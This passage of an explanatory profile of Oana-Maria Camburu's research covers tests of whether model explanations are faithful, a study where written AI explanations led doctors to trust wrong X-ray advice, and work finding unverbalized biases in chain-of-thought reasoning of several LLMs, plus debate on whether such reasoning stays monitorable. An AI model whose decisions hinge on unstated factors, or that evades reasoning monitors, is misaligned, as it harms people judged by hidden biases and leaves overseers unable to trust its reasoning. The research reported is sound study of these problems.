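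Siegel and colleagues replied that changing an input reveals something about a model's reasoning. If inserting a word shifts the model's probabilities, its answer depends on that word in that context, and researchers can check whether the explanation reflects this. They added that looking inside a model is not automatically more reliable. One method was supposed to detect from a model's internal activity when its answer contradicted information stored in the model, but researchers later found that it often picked up unrelated features. Siegel and colleagues suggested combining tests that change the input with tests that look inside the model.

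Parcalabescu and Frank were not persuaded, and in the published version of their paper they classed the probability measure as another test of self-consistency. They classed their own proposed measure the same way. It compares how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation.

The reply is convincing when a model fails the test. If an inserted word changed the answer and the explanation omits it, the explanation has left out something that mattered, whatever the test is called. The objection is stronger when a model passes, because an explanation can account for the inserted words and still be false elsewhere. Atanasova and colleagues had acknowledged that a model with a perfect score might still give unfaithful explanations.

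### Doctors and misleading explanations

Unlike these tests, *Fool Me Once?* examined how explanations affect the people who read them. Kayser, Camburu and colleagues asked 85 medical students and doctors to read chest X-rays with the help of an AI system. The participants had training in reading X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. People with this level of training are the most likely to benefit from such help. Most participants came from the UK and Romania, and all had passed a short screening quiz.

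Each participant read 80 X-rays. For each one, the AI suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant chose "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". The suggestions came in four forms, with 20 X-rays for each:

- the suggestion alone
- the suggestion with a heat map of the image regions that mattered to the AI
- the suggestion with an explanation in sentences
- the suggestion with both a heat map and sentences

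The team told participants that they were using four different AI systems, but the same network made all the suggestions. It had learned to write its explanations from MIMIC-NLE. The team selected the X-rays so that the network was right 70% of the time.

Three radiologists judged whether each suggestion was right and rated from 1 to 7 how much correct information each explanation contained. An explanation could contain correct information even when the suggestion was wrong. For example, it might accurately describe a shadow on the lung relevant to pneumonia, even though the patient didn't have pneumonia.

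Across all the X-rays, participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the four forms. Differences appeared when the team separated the cases by whether the AI was right and whether its explanation was good. In the table, a "good" explanation is one in the better-rated half.

| Cases | Comparison | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---:|
| AI wrong | Sentences vs heat map | −6.2 |
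| AI wrong | Sentences vs both | −7.3 |
| AI right, explanation poor | Sentences vs heat map | +6.6 |
| AI right, explanation poor | Sentences vs both | +5.7 |
| AI right with a good explanation, or wrong with a poor one | Both vs no explanation | +6.3 |
| AI right with a good explanation, or wrong with a poor one | Both vs sentences | +7.1 |
| AI right with a good explanation, or wrong with a poor one | Both vs heat map | +4.5 |

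Explanations written only in sentences made participants more likely to agree with the AI, which hurt them when it was wrong and helped them when it was right. They agreed with it 67.3% of the time with these explanations, against an average of 63.8% for the other forms. The effect was largest when the AI was wrong but its explanation contained a lot of correct information. Participants were then 10.1% more likely to agree with it than with no explanation.

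This is a problem for the 2021 tutorial's argument that plausible explanations can justifiably increase trust. It also complicates Camburu's requirement that explanations be correct, because correct details made wrong advice more persuasive.

Participants didn't notice the danger, and on average they ranked sentences alone as their favourite form of explanation and heat maps alone as their least favourite. They also estimated that the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with sentences, although the two were equally accurate. Adding a heat map to the sentences seems to have helped them judge when to trust the AI, while adding almost no time. They took about 43 seconds per X-ray with sentences, with or without a heat map, and 36 seconds with no explanation.

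The team publicly registered their plan for the study in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked out favourable results. But they made many comparisons, and some of the effects were no longer statistically significant after they corrected for this. The benefit of combining sentences and heat maps remained significant when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice.

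The setting was also artificial. Participants worked online for about an hour, with no consequences for patients and little time to learn the system's weaknesses. The team deliberately included many wrong suggestions and an even spread of good and bad explanations, so the effects might be larger or smaller in a hospital. Even the radiologists agreed only moderately about which suggestions were right.

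The radiologists rated whether the explanations were correct, but nobody tested whether they were faithful, meaning that they showed how the AI reached its answers. Faithful explanations might have helped doctors catch more of the AI's mistakes, but this study didn't test that.

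## Work at Imperial on what language models leave unsaid

### A turn towards AI safety

Camburu's descriptions of her interests changed between 2023 and 2025. Her biography in the June 2023 University of Edinburgh notice lists explainability for deep learning, with applications in language processing and in tasks that combine language and images, but doesn't mention safety. By November 2025, her biography for King's College London NLP listed "explainability, AI safety, and alignment". Her Imperial College London staff page also includes safety and alignment.

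Her talk at King's drew mostly on work from her UCL years. She covered ways to test whether explanations are faithful, then the study of doctors reading chest X-rays. By then she was also considering a language model's chain of thought, which the talk's abstract groups with the explanations she had studied since her doctorate.

Camburu has made few public statements about AI safety outside her papers. The papers are the best guide to her views, though she wrote them with co-authors.

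### Do larger models give more faithful explanations?

The study of self-explanations by Siegel and colleagues began while Camburu was at UCL. The first version, from March 2025, lists UCL as her only affiliation and covers 62 models from 8 families. Its title included "trade-offs but not Pareto dominance". The team later changed the title, extended the study to 75 models from 13 families and presented it at a 2026 workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations.

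As in 2024, they inserted adjectives and adverbs into a model's input and checked whether its explanation mentioned them. Their new measure, phi-CCT, is the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. It doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. Like the older insertion test, it ignores shifts in probability that don't change the answer, but they found that this simpler measure explains most of the variation in the 2024 measure.

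Suppose someone tries 100 insertions on each of three models, and 20 of them change the answer. These results are invented:

| Model | Mentioned, of the 20 that changed the answer | Mentioned, of the other 80 | phi-CCT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small, concise | 15 | 20 | 0.42 |
| Small, wordy | 18 | 40 | 0.32 |
| Large | 18 | 16 | 0.59 |

The wordy model mentions more of the words that mattered than the concise one, but also more of those that didn't, so neither is better on both counts. The large model is at least as good as each small model on both counts and better on at least one.

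In the experiments, larger models mentioned more of the words that mattered and fewer of those that didn't. Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions, mostly produced trade-offs between the two. The team compared tuned models with untuned ones that imitated human-written explanations. The untuned models mentioned fewer words of both kinds on e-SNLI and ComVE, where the human explanations were short, and more of both on ECQA, where they were long. When the team asked the tuned models for explanations of different lengths, the results for the two groups often lay at different points on the same trade-off curve.

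Siegel and colleagues suggested that the effect of size may be less encouraging than it sounds for anyone who wants to supervise powerful models by reading their reasons. If a problem has one natural solution and a model is good at finding it, an explanation that imitates a person's will also happen to be true of the model. But supervision matters most when people would object to the model's real reasons. The team proposed testing models on tasks that reward them for hiding how they decide.

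Other researchers disagree about how far the effect of size extends. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) links each doubling of model size to an increase of 11.9 percentage points in faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a different test, which measures whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour. The explanations did help, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Weak models gave less faithful explanations, but size made no consistent difference past a modest level of ability.

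### Biases in the Blind Spot

Camburu's next study looked for reasons that people might object to. She initiated the project, oversaw its strategy and helped design the experiments. Arcuschin led the project and wrote most of the paper, and he and Chanin ran the experiments. The team published the paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

Arcuschin and colleagues define an unverbalized bias as a factor that systematically shifts a model's decisions but that the model doesn't cite as a reason in its chain of thought. A model that only repeats a fact from the application hasn't cited it as a reason. "Bias" here means any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair.

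Earlier studies mostly tested for biases that researchers had thought of in advance. The team automated the search by using other language models:

1. One model reads 30 varied applications and proposes factors that might influence a decision. It doesn't see the tested model's answers.
2. Another model rewrites each application in two versions, which should differ only in the proposed factor.
3. The tested model decides on both versions. A statistical test, McNemar's test, checks whether the changed decisions favour one version more often than chance would explain.
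4. A third model reads the reasoning behind the changed decisions. The team discards the factor if more than 30% of that reasoning cites it.

They also dropped factors that the tested model often cited in its ordinary answers. Because testing many factors would produce some flukes, they tightened the significance threshold in proportion to the number of factors.

The models decided whom to interview for a technology job, which loans to approve and which students to admit to a university. The team tested Google's Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

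#### A sentence about religion

Claude Sonnet 4 made the loan decision that changed with a sentence about religion. It rejected one version of the application on the grounds that the applicant's debts were too high for his income, and approved the other on the grounds that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 pairs of applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

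The published figures imply that the decision changed in about 350 pairs, roughly 220 in favour of the minority applicant and 130 against. McNemar's test uses only these pairs. If religion made no difference, the changes should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in a million times.

The 130 changes in the other direction are a reason to be careful with the example. The team ran the models with some randomness, so even an identical application could get a different decision on a second run. The change in any single pair, including the published one, may not have been due to religion. The evidence that religion had an effect is the imbalance between the two directions across all the pairs. The 12.4% figure also doesn't mean the model concealed religion's influence in all the other changed decisions, since many of those may have had nothing to do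 with religion.

#### What else the team found

The table gives one example for each of several kinds of bias.

| Task | Model | Version favoured | Difference in approvals (percentage points) | Factor cited when the decision changed |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Admissions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Female applicant | 4.3 | 10.9% |
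| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Speaks Spanish | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Loans | Gemma 3 12B | Fluent English | 3.5 | 1.0% |

One loan applicant was a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 found the income suspicious for a janitor and raised the possibility of fraud. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan.

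All the gender biases favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic ones favoured minorities. Other researchers had already found biases in the same directions by hand, using the same résumés. The preferences for Spanish, fluent English and a formal tone were new, but they didn't appear consistently across the three tasks.

Grok 4.1 Fast had the fewest unverbalized biases, partly because it mentioned race and gender so often. It mentioned one racial factor in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. The method discards any factor that a model cites often, so a model could discriminate openly and still show few unverbalized biases. The method may also have discarded too many factors for Grok. Under the paper's definition, dismissing a factor counts as citing it, but its list of limitations includes some of Grok's dismissals, such as calling an applicant's heritage irrelevant,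 as mistakes by the filter.

#### How strong is the evidence?

The 52 biases that the team detected were small, averaging 3.4 percentage points, or about 34 decisions in every 1,000. Biases of that size could still affect many people if lenders or employers used such models widely. The team calls the estimates lower bounds because its strict thresholds exclude weaker effects. But those thresholds also tend to select factors whose effects happened to look large in the sample, so some individual estimates may be too high.

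The rewritten applications may also have differed in more than the intended factor. In a check on hiring with Gemma 3 12B, four factors that the team had flagged as biases raised the acceptance rate by an average of 1.6 points. Five factors that the team had not flagged, including willingness to relocate and skill with Microsoft Office, raised the rate by an average of 2.0 points. Some of these are sensible reasons to interview someone, but the result also fits a general preference for résumés with something added. Such a preference explains the gender results less easily, because swapping "he" for "she" adds nothing to a résumé.

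The loan and university applications were synthetic, and the method relied on AI judges throughout. The model that checked for cited factors matched human judgments on 84 of 100 samples. Its errors tended to make the team discard real unverbalized biases rather than report false ones. The team also instructed a model to follow biases and hide them, and detected 34 out of 40. However, the model was told always to approve one group and reject the other, so this test doesn't show much about how well the method detects a shift of three points.

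Developers have since replaced these models with much more capable ones, whose biases may differ. The study is still good evidence that a chain of thought can look sensible and omit something that influenced the decision.

### Can people still monitor written reasoning?

Emmons and colleagues argued more hopefully in 2025 that when a task is hard enough for a model to need its chain of thought, the model struggles to hide what it is doing from a monitor. Arcuschin and colleagues describe this argument as distinguishing reasoning that produces an answer from reasoning that only justifies one. A model planning a complicated cyberattack, for example, might have to work out the steps in writing, where a monitor could catch them.

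A model probably doesn't need much written reasoning to approve or reject a loan, so the biases that Camburu's team found don't refute this argument. The team replies that even necessary reasoning may leave out some of what influenced the answer. In the janitor's case, a monitor could read all the reasoning about his income and credit score without learning that his ethnicity may have affected how the model judged them. Monitoring may therefore work better against long, complicated plans than against small preferences that need no planning.

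Even the more hopeful case depends on models continuing to need written reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, supported monitoring alongside other safety methods but warned that the opportunity might be fragile. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent, partly because better initial training makes them better at reasoning without writing anything down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems in the institute's tests without written steps that would take a strong student about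 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models.

Comparing a model's decisions on paired inputs would work even if the model wrote no reasoning. But it can only detect the influence of factors that a person or another model has identified for testing.
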